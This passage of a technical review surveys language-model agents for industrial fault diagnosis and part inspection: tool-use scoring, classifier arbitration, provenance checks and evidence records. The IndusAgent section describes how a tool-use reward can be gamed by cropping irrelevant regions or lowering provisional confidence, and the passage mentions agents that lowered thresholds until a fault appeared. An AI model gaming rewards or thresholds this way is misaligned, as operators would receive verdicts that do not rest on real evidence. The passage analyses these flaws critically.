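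Their data show only that the best of their four configurations didn't close the gap. They compared two models from one family and did not try alternatives such as a fixed script that runs all 13 tools in order and leaves the model to write only the report. They also suggest that design choices take effect only once a model is capable enough, but luna's equipment raised its score on the hardest task from 0.14 to 0.80, which is at least as good as terra's 0.69 without the threshold file.

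### Scoring whether the agent called the right tool

The acoustics benchmark scores only the final answer. *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) also scores the choice of tool. This is possible because a rule fixes the right choice in advance. The test uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, with 21 fault types and 52 measured variables.

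The agent first calls a single neural network that returns a probability for each fault. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, the agent should report that fault. Otherwise it should call a second tool, which combines several networks, and tell the operator about the plausible alternatives. An agent that skips the second call will tend to name only one fault, so the operator may not learn that the diagnosis was uncertain.

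Liang and Sin tested ten language models on 100 cases, half with low uncertainty and half with high. A program checked tool adherence, or whether the agent made the tool calls the rule required. Another language model scored the diagnosis and the report. It gave the diagnosis 1 point if the main fault was correct and 0.5 if the true fault appeared only among the alternatives, and it rated the report from 1 to 5.

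One worked case shows how the scores can diverge. Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed fault 15 with about 30% probability and listed fault 21 (29.17%) and fault 9 (11.84%) as alternatives. The diagnosis earned 0.5, so the true fault was one of the alternatives, while tool adherence received full marks. The report deserves credit for being open about the uncertainty. But its advice to the operator was to check for symptoms of faults 15 and 21, without naming any, and the judge still gave it 5 out of 5 for quality. The judge's listed criteria cover clarity, usefulness and a suitable level of caution, but not whether the evidence is physically linked to the fault.

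Even models with perfect tool adherence had a diagnostic score of only about 0.83, including half points. Liang and Sin attribute this limit to the diagnostic networks, since an agent that sticks to its tools has only the information they return. Tool adherence here measures how well an agent follows a simple rule that a few lines of code could apply. An open-ended inspection requires the agent to judge which measurement would distinguish between the likely causes, which the adherence score doesn't test.

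### Rewarding tool use only when the verdict is right

Developers can also train a model to choose tools. *IndusAgent* (2026) describes a system that inspects photographs of products and surfaces, so its results are directly relevant to finished parts. The model can crop or enhance the image, measure distances in pixels, compare regions, analyse texture or query a larger model. It gives a provisional verdict, makes up to four tool calls, reads the results and gives its final verdict.

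After learning from worked examples, the model practises by trial and error. The training software has it attempt each image four times, scores the attempts and makes the behaviour in the better ones more likely. The score, or reward, is:

R = A × (1 + 0.8 L + 0.6 T + 0.5 U) + F

A is 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. L measures how well the box the model draws overlaps the true defect, T is 1 if it names the right defect type, and F adds 0.05 for following the required format. The tool term is:

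U = 0.3 B − 0.1 N

N is the number of calls. B is 1 if at least one call ran successfully and the model's confidence in its final verdict rose between the two rounds, and 0 otherwise.

When the verdict is correct, one call followed by a rise in confidence adds 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.10 to the reward. With three calls, the bonus and the penalty cancel out, and a single call with no rise in confidence lowers the reward by 0.05. This trains the model to make few calls and to prefer those that tend to precede a more confident, correct verdict.

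The bonus does not directly teach the model to gather good evidence. *IndusAgent* acknowledges in its appendix that a "successful" call means only that the tool ran, and that confidence may rise because of the second round of reasoning rather than the tool's result. The model can earn the full bonus after cropping an irrelevant corner. In principle, it could also earn the bonus by being less confident in its provisional verdict.

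When the verdict is wrong, A is zero and the tool term disappears, so the reward does not rise for a well-chosen crop or fall for four pointless calls. Better tool choice would help most on images where all four attempts are wrong, but the rewards for those attempts can differ only in format, so the model learns nothing from them about which tool might have revealed the defect.

The rule seems to improve verdicts. Balanced accuracy averaged 83.5% over five image collections, compared with 80.5% for a version that gave the same rewards whether or not the verdict was right. This comparison tests the whole rule, including the rewards for location and defect type, so it doesn't isolate the effect on tool use.

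The agent's explanations are weaker than its verdicts. On average, it flagged 86.3% of defective images, but its box overlapped the true defect by at least half in only 48.6%. This overlap measure, which Ahangar and colleagues used, is strict for small flaws. Even so, in more than a third of defective images, the agent appears to have correctly rejected the item but marked the defect poorly or not at all. On one collection of metal parts, it caught 95.4% of the defects but rejected half of the sound parts.

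### Misreading a correct result

An agent can also choose the right tool, get a correct result and draw the opposite conclusion from it. *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation* (Pak, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2025) reports such a case from a system that assesses alloys for laser 3D printing. Its tools calculate which combinations of laser power and speed would melt the metal powder too little and leave pores, a defect called lack of fusion. An alloy with fewer such combinations is easier to print.

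The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, was asked for a hard alloy and compared three candidates. The tools correctly mapped the defect region of each. The model recommended Enhanced Maraging Steel for its supposedly small defect region, which was the largest of the three.

Pak and colleagues suspect that the format of the tool's output caused the error, and they recommend clearer field names. The tool returned the defective settings as a bare list of number pairs, such as (100, 100) and (150, 100). The model may have read these as the safe settings, which would have made a longer list look like an advantage. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the format doesn't always cause an error. When the same system compared two corrosion-resistant alloys, the model correctly described the listed settings as lack-of-fusion conditions and preferred the alloy with 3 of them to the one with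 17.

Misreadings of this kind are harder to notice than a crash or a hang. In another run, the system hung on a request about "Tool Steel", possibly because its list contained several tool steels and the request didn't specify one. It produced no recommendation, so the user could see that something had failed. The maraging-steel answer, however, included a plausible reason based on a real calculation. A script that checked only the numbers in the text could miss the mistake, because the false claim was a comparison. To catch it, the script would have to count the defective settings for each alloy and check whether the counts supported the word "smaller".

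## How agents weigh a classifier's verdict against their own reading

Some tools return a verdict instead of a measurement. If a language model has both a classifier's label and the data behind it, the two may point to different diagnoses, and the model has to choose. It can make two kinds of error. In a missed correction, the model misreads the data, and its final verdict stays wrong even though the classifier is right. In a harmful acceptance, the model reads the data correctly, but the classifier is wrong and the final verdict becomes wrong too.

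Some systems don't let the language model choose between a classifier's verdict and its own reading. In Chen and colleagues' milling system, the model only explains a label that has already been assigned, and Liang and Sin's rule determines which network the agent reports. Kim studied what happens when the model is free to decide.

### Three calls for each case

Kim calls the language model three times per case. The first call supplies the evidence and a fixed list of diagnoses, and the answer is the model's unaided judgement. The second repeats the prompt exactly. The third adds an external diagnosis to the same evidence, and its answer is the combined verdict.

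The repeat is needed because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kim set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, but the providers' servers can still introduce variation. Without the repeat, an evaluator would attribute changes to the external diagnosis even when they would have happened without it.

The measure of harmful switching subtracts this background instability:

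H = P(z_a ≠ y | z_0 = y) − P(z_r ≠ y | z_0 = y)

Here y is the true class, z_0 the unaided label, z_r the label from the repeat and z_a the label given after the external diagnosis. Both probabilities cover only cases the model got right at first. Suppose a model first gets 40 cases right, then gets 10 of them wrong after bad advice and 2 wrong on the repeat. Its harmful switching is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

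A model that ignored every external label would score about zero on this measure, however many useful corrections it threw away. Kim therefore also subtracts the accuracy of the better component from that of the combined verdict:

Δ = average over models of [combined accuracy − max(unaided accuracy, specialist accuracy)]

Comparing the combined verdict with the classifier's alone is a harder test than comparing it with the unaided language model's. Almost any decent classifier will help a language model that interprets process data poorly, but a factory that already has the classifier needs to know whether adding the language model improves on it.

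### The specialist did better alone

The main test used 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, with 25 normal runs and 25 for each of five faults, such as the loss of a feed stream or a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. Each prompt described how the process variables differed from normal operation and defined the possible faults. The specialist model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on 300 other runs. Kim fixed the protocol before running the test with seven language models.

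The models were right in 64.67% of cases on average without help. The specialist's label raised this to 77.43%, still 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0) below the specialist's accuracy of 83.33%. The models would have reached 92.76% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the specialist had it.

The counts behind these averages cover 1,050 verdicts, one for each model on each run:

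| Which source was right alone | Cases | Combined verdict right | Combined verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The combined verdict was correct in (580 − 9) + (295 − 140) + (99 − 15) + (76 − 73) = 813 of 1,050 cases, or 77.43%. In the same table, the specialist was right in 580 + 295 = 875 cases, and at least one source was right in 974.

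The models missed 140 corrections and made 15 harmful acceptances. They had more chances to miss a correction, but they also made that error at a higher rate, 47.5% against 15.2%. The combination got 149 cases wrong that the specialist alone got right, and got 87 right that the specialist got wrong. With everything else unchanged, it would have matched the specialist if the models had missed 78 corrections instead of 140.

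An agent can fail to correct its diagnosis and still detect that a fault exists. In one of Kim's examples, the composition of a feed stream had changed, but Qwen 3.8 diagnosed the loss of a different feed stream in both the first call and the repeat. When the specialist then gave it the correct fault, it kept its own answer. An operator would have known that something was wrong but would have started by investigating the wrong cause.

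Nearly all the harmful acceptances were false alarms. The specialist reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs. Unaided, the language models reported one in only 8 of their 175 verdicts on normal runs. In 94 cases, a model correctly labelled a run as normal when the specialist had reported a fault. After seeing the specialist's verdict, the models kept the correct label in 80 of those cases and copied its diagnosis of a sticking valve in the other 14.

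The language models therefore did better than the specialist mainly in one class, which should make it easier to choose between the sources. But the prompt gave only the specialist's label, without its confidence or its past accuracy on each class, so it didn't indicate that the specialist's alarms on normal runs were unreliable. Kim's breakdown covers false alarms on normal runs but doesn't show how many missed corrections let a faulty run pass as normal, which would be the most serious outcome in an inspection.

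### Different models, opposite habits

The average conceals large differences between the seven models:

| Model | Unaided accuracy | Combined accuracy | Corrections accepted | Specialist errors resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
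| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate model without the specialist classifier's label and the most accurate with it. It accepted nearly every correction, but also 9 of the classifier's 12 errors in cases it had first diagnosed correctly. It reached 126 correct verdicts, one more than the classifier's 125, mostly by copying the label. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted neither corrections nor errors, and was equally accurate with and without the label.

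Opus and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy, and neither was good at telling when the classifier was right. Opus would have reached 93.3% accuracy if it had always chosen correctly between the classifier's verdict and its own reading. Some of the counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. For example, 0 acceptances in 15 cases is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 20%. The difference in acceptance rates between the two models is nevertheless far too large to be chance, and a factory that replaced one with the other would get a different pattern of errors from the same classifier and prompt.

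### Attempts to improve the choice

Kim repeated the plant test with two changes to the prompt and then with a different specialist, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees):

| Version of the test | Specialist alone | Combined | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 83.3% | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Instruction to arbitrate | 83.3% | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
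| Same instruction, plus the model's earlier label | 83.3% | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Random-forest specialist | 84.0% | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

The instruction to arbitrate described both the classifier's verdict and the model's own diagnosis as fallible, and told the model to choose whichever the case evidence supported better, without automatically deferring to either. Although it seems neutral, this wording may have favoured the model's own diagnosis, because that diagnosis is already the model's view of what the evidence supports. The results shifted in that direction.

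Showing the models their earlier labels had a much larger effect. Harmful acceptances disappeared, but nearly three-quarters of the available corrections went unused. Sonnet, which had relied most on the specialist, fell from 79.3% with the instruction alone to 65.3%. Kim always placed the earlier label just before the request for a decision, so the label's position may have caused some of the effect.

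The same trade-off appears in general question answering. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) gave small open models factual questions along with a tool's answer that was sometimes wrong. Unlike most of Kim's models, theirs tended to follow the tool even when it was wrong. The four trained to follow instructions kept a correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to assess which source was more likely to be right, it kept its correct answers 32 percentage points more often but followed correct tools 9 points less often. A prompt that let it abstain and report the conflict cut its use of correct tools from 88% to 24%. In both studies, prompts mostly changed how readily a model followed the outside source and had less effect on how well it judged when to do so.

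More reasoning effort helped the models read the process data but did not clearly help them combine their own reading with the classifier's verdict. In four models that Kim tested at a higher reasoning setting, accuracy rose by 5.2 points without the verdict and by 2.2 points with it, and the second gain could be due to chance. The models still missed about half of the available corrections.

Kim did not test a separate program trained to choose between the sources, but there is some evidence for that approach in medicine. *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) describes a trained selector that sends each chest X-ray query to one of several specialist models. On one collection, its F1 score was 43.80%, compared with 13.35% for the best single specialist and 11.98% for the best competing selection method. On another collection, a language-model router scored 24.44%, about the same as the best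 single specialist, although perfect selection would have scored 66.22%. These systems chose among specialists, not between a specialist and the language model's own reading. A factory with labelled cases could test a similar selector on its own data.

### Fault-specific evidence and bad advice

Better physical evidence reduced harmful switching on the Case Western bearing recordings. Kim gave the models deliberately wrong advice, presented as the suspicion of an engineer who had inspected the equipment. The models saw either the generic or the fault-specific vibration summary described earlier, and the comparison included only cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with both summaries.

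Average harmful switching fell from 0.341 with the generic summary to 0.095 with the fault-specific one, a reduction of 0.246 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.405). Qwen 3.8 improved most, from 0.667 to 0.185, while GLM-5.3 stayed at 0.214. Each model had 14 to 36 cases, so the average is more reliable than the individual results.

Kim found no such gain on the plant data, where harmful switching was 0.107 with the original summary and 0.124 with a reorganised one. But the revised bearing summary added new calculations and stated which fault each frequency indicated, whereas the reorganised plant summary only grouped the same measurements by subsystem. The plant result suggests that tidier presentation isn't enough, but a new fault-specific calculation, such as a heat balance around the reactor, might still help.

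The bearing experiment also doesn't examine the more common error in the plant test. Every bearing case began with a correct diagnosis and wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether better evidence makes a model more willing to accept a correction.

Fault-specific evidence can also change which errors a model makes unaided. On XJTU-SY, a dataset of bearings run to failure, the share of damaged bearings labelled normal fell from 48.3% to 0.6% with this evidence, while the share of normal bearings labelled damaged rose from 26.1% to 87.5%. Overall accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 51.4%. An inspector might accept many more false rejects to avoid missing damage, but overall accuracy doesn't reveal that trade-off.

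Kim also used real classifiers on the bearing data. Across 22 comparisons on the Paderborn and XJTU-SY collections, the combined verdict was clearly worse than the better source in three and clearly better in one, where Qwen 3.8 beat the better source by 15.9 points on XJTU-SY. The other 18 were inconclusive. On the Case Western data, all 28 combinations scored below the better source, but the two classifiers made only three and six errors in 72 cases, too few for a reliable estimate. Because both classifiers were already right in more than 90% of cases, a language model could lower their accuracy much more than it could raise it.

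### How far the result carries

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the analysis code is not yet public. Its main data come from a simulation and cover only five faults. The one check on data from production equipment used 20 wafers from a semiconductor etching machine. In that check, three models reversed 6 of their 23 correct verdicts after receiving wrong advice, but the advice did not come from a classifier, so the check could not measure missed corrections.

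Kim also chose the plant specialist partly because it made enough errors. Each of the two candidates had to make at least 15 errors on 150 development runs and leave enough cases that only the language models got right. Both qualified, and Kim picked the one with more of those cases, 101 against 80. This is reasonable for a study of how models choose between sources, since they would rarely have reason to overrule a nearly perfect specialist. However, the choice means the 92.76% ceiling probably overstates what a typical pairing could achieve. The shortfall doesn't seem to depend on the choice, because the rejected candidate produced a similar shortfall of 5.7 points.

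The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. It introduced the specialist's label as a prior that was "not itself physical evidence", which Kim acknowledges may have encouraged the models to discount it. The prompt also opened by telling the model to use only the evidence and the static reference. A model that took both statements literally would ignore the specialist, as Opus appears to have done. Some of the 140 missed corrections may therefore reflect the prompt's instructions more than poor judgement. Repeating the test without these phrases, and with the specialist's accuracy stated, would help to separate the two causes. It would also be cheap, since all of Kim's plant experiments together cost about $152 in model fees.

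How the label reaches the model may also affect whether the model accepts it. Kim put the label in the prompt, whereas an inspection agent would usually get it from a tool call. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, compared these routes by giving six models corrupted results. The models adopted 40.2% of the results when they came from a program the model had run, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same results in the prompt. The route made little difference for wrong web-search results or wrong summaries from another language model, so the effect may not extend to classifiers. If it does, an agent that calls its own classifier could accept more corrections than Kim's models did, but also more errors.

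Models accepted the tool's output much more often in Yang and colleagues' main test. Across 14 models, plausible but wrong search results replaced 56.4% of the answers the models had got right without the tool. A developer therefore can't assume that a given agent will favour its own reading, as most of Kim's agents did, and needs to measure both errors with the real classifier and the real prompt.

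### A good argument for rejecting the right label

Kim asked the models for a label without reasons, so the study contains no explanations to examine. Its implications for explanations must be inferred, though the inference is fairly direct. In the feed-stream case, an explanation of Qwen 3.8's wrong diagnosis could have cited real deviations in the feed variables. Every number could have matched the evidence record, and the argument could have sounded convincing to an engineer, without any mention that a classifier had already identified the right fault.

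In mathematics, too, a model may follow its own reasoning over a tool's correct result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, describe a problem that asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to a curve. The model's code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model reached 18 in its written reasoning and gave that as its answer. This pattern, which they call "Tool Ignored", accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four problem sets.

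The opposite error can be just as hard to see in the final text. In Yang and colleagues' study, the reasoning of two models included a mention of a conflict in 88 to 96% of the runs where they adopted a corrupted calculation. Yet across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a wrong search result or calculation included a warning to the user. Varlamov and colleagues had two people read 120 answers given after a wrong tool result, and none of the answers mentioned the disagreement. The prompts had asked for a short answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged comment.

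If Sonnet had cited only process measurements to explain the 56 corrections it accepted in Kim's test, its explanations would probably have had the same flaw as the borrowed label in the bracket example.

An evidence record can preserve the disagreement even when the explanation omits it. The software would ask the model for its unaided judgement before showing it the specialist's label, store both labels with the final verdict, and flag the case for review whenever the two labels differ. In Kim's main test, this would have flagged every missed correction and harmful acceptance, which together made up 155 of the 237 wrong verdicts. But a person would have had to check at least 394 of the 1,050 cases. The flag would also have missed the 9 errors made when both labels were right, and any case in which both labels were wrong in the same way.

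## Designs that tie each claim to a tool output

An evidence record lets someone check an agent's explanation after the fact. Some developers instead build the check into the agent, so that a claim that no tool output supports should never reach the operator. Their designs differ in whether fixed software or another language model does the checking, and in what counts as support for a claim.

### Tracing every number to a tool

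Multi-agent knowledge analysis (MAKA), the system in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, has the strictest rule about numbers. The researchers milled 16 titanium rotor blades, scanned each one and compared it with the design at 15 pairs of points on opposite faces. MAKA combines these scans with cutting simulations and a searchable collection of facts from four machining papers to suggest tool-path corrections for the next blade. It doesn't accept or reject finished blades.

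A central agent passes the user's request to an analysis agent, which must get any nontrivial number from a fixed program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The analysis agent returns its answer with the tool calls, their arguments and outputs, and a provenance map, which links each reported quantity to the tool output it came from.

A critic agent then checks that the answer addresses the request, that every number appears in the provenance map, that every claim from the literature cites a retrieved fact, and that the proposed correction is physically plausible and within set limits. The critic can accept the answer, send it back for revision or escalate it to a person. If the answer still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the critic must escalate it.

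These checks should catch the swapped digits in the bracket example, because no tool returned 4,180 Hz. They are less reliable at catching errors about what a number refers to. In one published run, the user asked for corrections based on blades 4 to 16. The two offsets in each row of the answer have a ratio of 0.466, the tangent of the cutter's 25° tilt, as the formula requires. But the text wrongly describes them as values for "inspection pairs 4–16", when the table covers all 15 pairs, from 2+17 to 16+31.

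A tool's name can also claim more than its calculation supports. To estimate cutter wear, MAKA takes the deviation at each pair of points, subtracts the part that a simulation attributes to the machine's path errors, and fits a straight line to the rest across the series of blades:

u_n = c + b × (n − 1) + ε_n

Here u_n is the remaining deviation on blade n, c is a constant baseline, b is the change per blade and ε_n is scatter. The wear estimate is the total drift by the last of N blades, b × (N − 1). A machine that slowly warmed up or a fixture that gradually loosened could produce the same slope. The researchers warn against attributing c to the bending of the blade alone, and they call the wear estimate a proxy. If an agent dropped that qualification and reported the drift as "caused by tool wear", its provenance map would still be complete.

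Claims from the literature have a similar weakness, because a critic that only checks for a citation would accept a claim that has little bearing on the case. When a user asked why the blades deflect, the agent listed several factors, starting with a cited claim that deflection increases significantly when the cutting force varies faster than 1,500 Hz. The simulated cuts used spindle speeds of 917 and 3,667 revolutions per minute, and the feed rates imply a cutter with six teeth. The teeth would therefore strike the blade about 92 or 367 times per second. Both rates are far below 1,500 Hz, so this factor probably explains little of the deflection.

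The researchers measured tool selection and did not score explanations. They wrote 75 questions, 25 for each of three depths of tool use, and compared MAKA with a single language model that had the same tools. A run passed if its calls, arguments and order matched scripts written by experts. Across six open models, the results were:

| Tool calls needed | MAKA's gain over a single model |
|---|---|
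| One | Up to 20 percentage points; several models already scored 100% alone |
| Two, the second using the first's result | Up to 87.5 points |
| Three or more | At least 32 points |

The 87.5 doesn't fit a set of 25 questions worth 4 points each, so the number of questions for that model may have been different. The structure still clearly helps most when one calculation depends on the result of another.

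To test the critic, the researchers damaged the first routing step by removing some of the hints about which tools a question needed. They then ran each question with and without the critic. The critic raised the average F1 score for tool selection from 0.29 to 0.67 and fully repaired the set of tools in 61% of the damaged runs (45% to 81% depending on the model). This shows that the critic can detect a missing calculation. The researchers did not plant invented numbers or implausible corrections to see whether it would catch them.

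Models can have a source to cite and still answer incorrectly. In a separate test, access to the collection of facts raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 47% to 57%. The models still answered 43% of the questions incorrectly, even though the questions came from the same four papers as the facts.

### Testing a tool before its result counts

A provenance map does not distinguish reliable tool outputs from unreliable ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' Agentic4PDM system, fixed software called the host first tests each tool on cases with known answers. Most of the data come from bearings and motors on test rigs, but one dataset contains 330 recordings from a customer's quality inspection of bearings on a production line.

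For each possible diagnosis, the host retrieves the most similar labelled recording. Two language-model analysts compare the new recording with these references and list the plausible diagnoses, and in the standard mode the labels from two trained classifiers join the list. Another language model, the judge, then investigates in rounds:

1. The judge declares which signal properties are still unresolved, choosing from a register of 48.
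2. The host offers tools that measure those properties.
3. The judge commits to a batch of tools that covers everything it declared, before it sees any result.
4. The host runs the whole batch. Each tool ranks the diagnoses by how closely the new recording matches each reference. If the most important sensor channels disagree about the winner, the result can't support any diagnosis.

Once the host has measured a property, the judge can't declare it again. This rule prevents the judge from acting like Hildenbrand and colleagues' acoustics agents, which lowered their thresholds until a fault appeared. The drawback is that the rule seems to apply even if the tool failed or gave no clear winner, so the judge can't ask for a better measurement.

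In the next step, the influence gate, the host gives the same tool the labelled references one at a time, as if their diagnoses were unknown. If the tool identifies every one correctly, its result on the new recording becomes "corroborative" and can count as checked support. Otherwise the result is "advisory", which means it can suggest what to investigate next or add to the case for a diagnosis, but shouldn't overturn another result by itself.

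To pass, a tool must identify every reference correctly, but there are only three, one for each possible diagnosis. Random guessing would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The judge can choose from 25 tools, so if all of them were useless on a particular recording, about one would be expected to pass by luck.

At finalization, the host admits the judge's diagnosis if it was on the candidate list before any measurement and if at least one round of measurement has taken place. A diagnosis that never meets both conditions goes to the user marked "not admitted". Neither condition requires a corroborative result, so an admitted diagnosis may rest entirely on advisory ones. The first condition also means that if the analysts and classifiers all overlook the true fault, no later measurement can add it to the list.

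Nguyen and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis. On recordings chosen to represent each public dataset, their system scored 86.12% for the University of Ottawa bearings, 52.93% for electric motors and 38.54% for the Paderborn bearings. The average across the three datasets was 59.20%, about 7.5 points above the best competing method. On the customer's recordings, the system scored 73.95%, more than 12 points above the next best. ZARA, an agent that selects from signal features chosen on the training data, did better on Paderborn, with 43.23%.

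The agent also improved on its own classifiers, which most of Kim's combinations failed to do. In the Paderborn and motor cases where both classifiers gave the same label, it corrected a shared error in 17.2% of cases and replaced a correct label with a wrong one in 9.2%. But these classifiers left much more room for improvement than Kim's plant specialist. One had an average macro F1 of only 49%.

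To see what each control contributed, Nguyen and colleagues removed them in turn on the Paderborn data:

| Version | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.24% | 38.54% |
| No analyst reports | 46.35% | 37.72% |
| No finalization | 45.40% | 38.02% |
| No influence gate | 42.60% | 36.70% |
| No request gate (steps 1 to 3) | 39.96% | 33.35% |
| References chosen without one per diagnosis | 37.20% | 29.89% |
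| Neither gate | 36.31% | 30.53% |

Making the judge state its question before measuring helped more than grading the results afterwards. The benefit of the influence gate is hard to explain on this dataset. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the gate shows the judge which results are reliable, but the grades carried almost no information about reliability. On the Paderborn recordings that had both corroborative and advisory results, the corroborative ones named the true diagnosis 48.06% of the time and the advisory ones 47.86%. Perhaps the judge benefited from having any fixed rule for settling conflicts.

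The grades were much more informative on the Ottawa bearings and the motors. On the bearings, corroborative results were right 82.24% of the time, compared with 64.64% for advisory results. On the motors, the figures were 55.56% and 34.26%, but only 30% of the recordings had a corroborative result. Repeating the removal test on these two datasets would show the influence gate's effect much more clearly.

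Even a corroborative result is evidence of resemblance, which is weaker than evidence of a mechanism. The system's best-performing tools include ones that compare amplitude profiles and the distribution of signal values. When such a tool supports an outer-race fault, the recording looks more like the outer-race reference than the other references. A peak at the ball-pass frequency would also connect the signal to the bearing's geometry.

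All this takes about 27 minutes and 102,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per recording. Nguyen and colleagues intend the system for on-demand use in difficult cases, and at that speed it could not check every bearing on a line.

### A language model as the reviewer

In InsightX Agent, an X-ray system by Liu and colleagues, the language model itself checks the detector's marks in six stages. It assesses the image as a whole, examines each marked region, rejects likely false alarms such as imaging artefacts or normal edges, adjusts the confidence values, checks the list for consistency and writes the result. Each region ends up confirmed, uncertain or rejected.

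The paper presents these stages as equations with thresholds and weights, but Liu and colleagues explain that the model doesn't calculate any of them. It judges the visual evidence to be "strong", "moderate" or "weak", and the prompt links each word to a decision. The same model therefore reviews the evidence and writes the explanation, so a misjudgement in the review will probably appear in the explanation as a reason.

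The test used 143 X-ray images of aluminium castings, such as car wheels, from the public GDXray+ collection. Images of the same part series also appeared in the training data. The results, averaged over three runs, separate the detector's contribution from that of the review, which Liu and colleagues call reflection:

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision, small defects | Recall, small defects |
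|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.18% | 7.86% | 2.05% | 0.08% | 1.47% |
| Detector alone | 92.68% | 98.94% | 95.71% | 90.95% | 98.51% |
| Detector and reflection | 94.77% | 98.38% | 96.54% | 91.49% | 97.08% |

Precision is the share of marked regions that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the system marks. Nearly all of the 96.54% comes from the detector. Reflection adds 0.83 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.65 points for both configurations).

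The F1 score doesn't show that reflection trades fewer false alarms for more missed defects. For every 1,000 real defects, the detector alone would miss about 11 and raise 78 false alarms. With reflection, the system would miss about 16 and raise 54. For small defects, misses rise from about 15 to 29 while false alarms fall only from 98 to 90, so reflection discards more real defects than false alarms. These differences are small and come from three runs, but a factory inspecting safety-critical castings would want to rule out the extra misses before switching reflection on. Reflection can't recover defects the detector missed, because its final categories contain only regions the detector proposed.

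Liu and colleagues illustrate the quality of the explanations with three cases of reflection but don't measure it. In one case, the model marked a faint region with a confidence of 0.472 as uncertain and referred it to an expert. In the other two, it removed duplicate boxes around the same defect. They didn't score whether the stated reasons matched the images, and they acknowledge that they ran no formal evaluation with users.

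The model learned its report format from about 100 sample reports, which commercial language models drafted and people checked. The format requires visual evidence for each statement, but a model can learn to write sentences in that form without learning to examine images more carefully. This is a good reason to measure the quality of the explanations.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the language model a finished evidence record, as Chen and colleagues do, but on a larger scale. Their Condition Insight Agent assesses industrial equipment from maintenance records, so it is further from part inspection than the X-ray system is.

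Fixed programs condense work orders, meter readings, alerts and a list of known failure modes into an evidence packet, and the model never receives the raw meter readings. For a meter that counts running hours, the programs report resets, unusual rates and long periods without change. For a temperature or pressure gauge, they calculate how many standard deviations each reading is from the average.

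Such evidence is reproducible, but it can still omit an important reading. In a set of N readings, no reading can lie more than (N − 1) / √N standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. With ten readings the limit is 2.85, so software using the common threshold of 3 could not flag any of them, however hot the machine became. O'Donncha and colleagues don't state their threshold, and a separate check for sudden changes might catch such a reading. If neither check did, the model could accurately report that the packet contained no anomaly even though the machine had overheated.

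The model uses the packet to write observations and recommendations and to label the equipment "Normal", "Needs attention" or "Not enough data". A separate set of rules assigns one of the same labels based on signals such as overdue work orders and alerts, and software compares the two labels. The comparison covers only the overall label, so a wrong reason could go undetected when the label is right.

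O'Donncha and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether each statement had support:

| Input and prompt | Unsupported statements | Agreement with the rule-based label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, simple prompt | 21.4% | 68% |
| Evidence packet, simple prompt | 0.3% | 70% |
| Evidence packet, prompt containing the rules | 0.8% | 91% |

The drop in unsupported statements from 21.4% to 0.3% probably overstates the benefit of the packet. A statement counts as unsupported if nothing in the packet matches it, so a model working from raw data could be marked down for reporting a real reading that the packet left out. The agreement column measures only how well the model followed the rules, because nobody compared either label with the actual condition of the equipment.

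The agent has run in two deployments. One was an early-access feature in a commercial maintenance platform, where its recommendations were only advisory. The other covered about 1,500 pieces of equipment of 16 types at 14 sites, and the agent labelled a substantial share of them "Not enough data". Practitioners estimated that they take 20 to 30 minutes to collect the evidence for one machine. The agent takes 15 to 30 seconds, but a person still has to check its answer. O'Donncha and colleagues don't report how many flagged machines had faults or how many faults the agent missed.

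They report that practitioners overrode it mainly because of local knowledge and planned changes in operation, information that rarely reaches a maintenance database.

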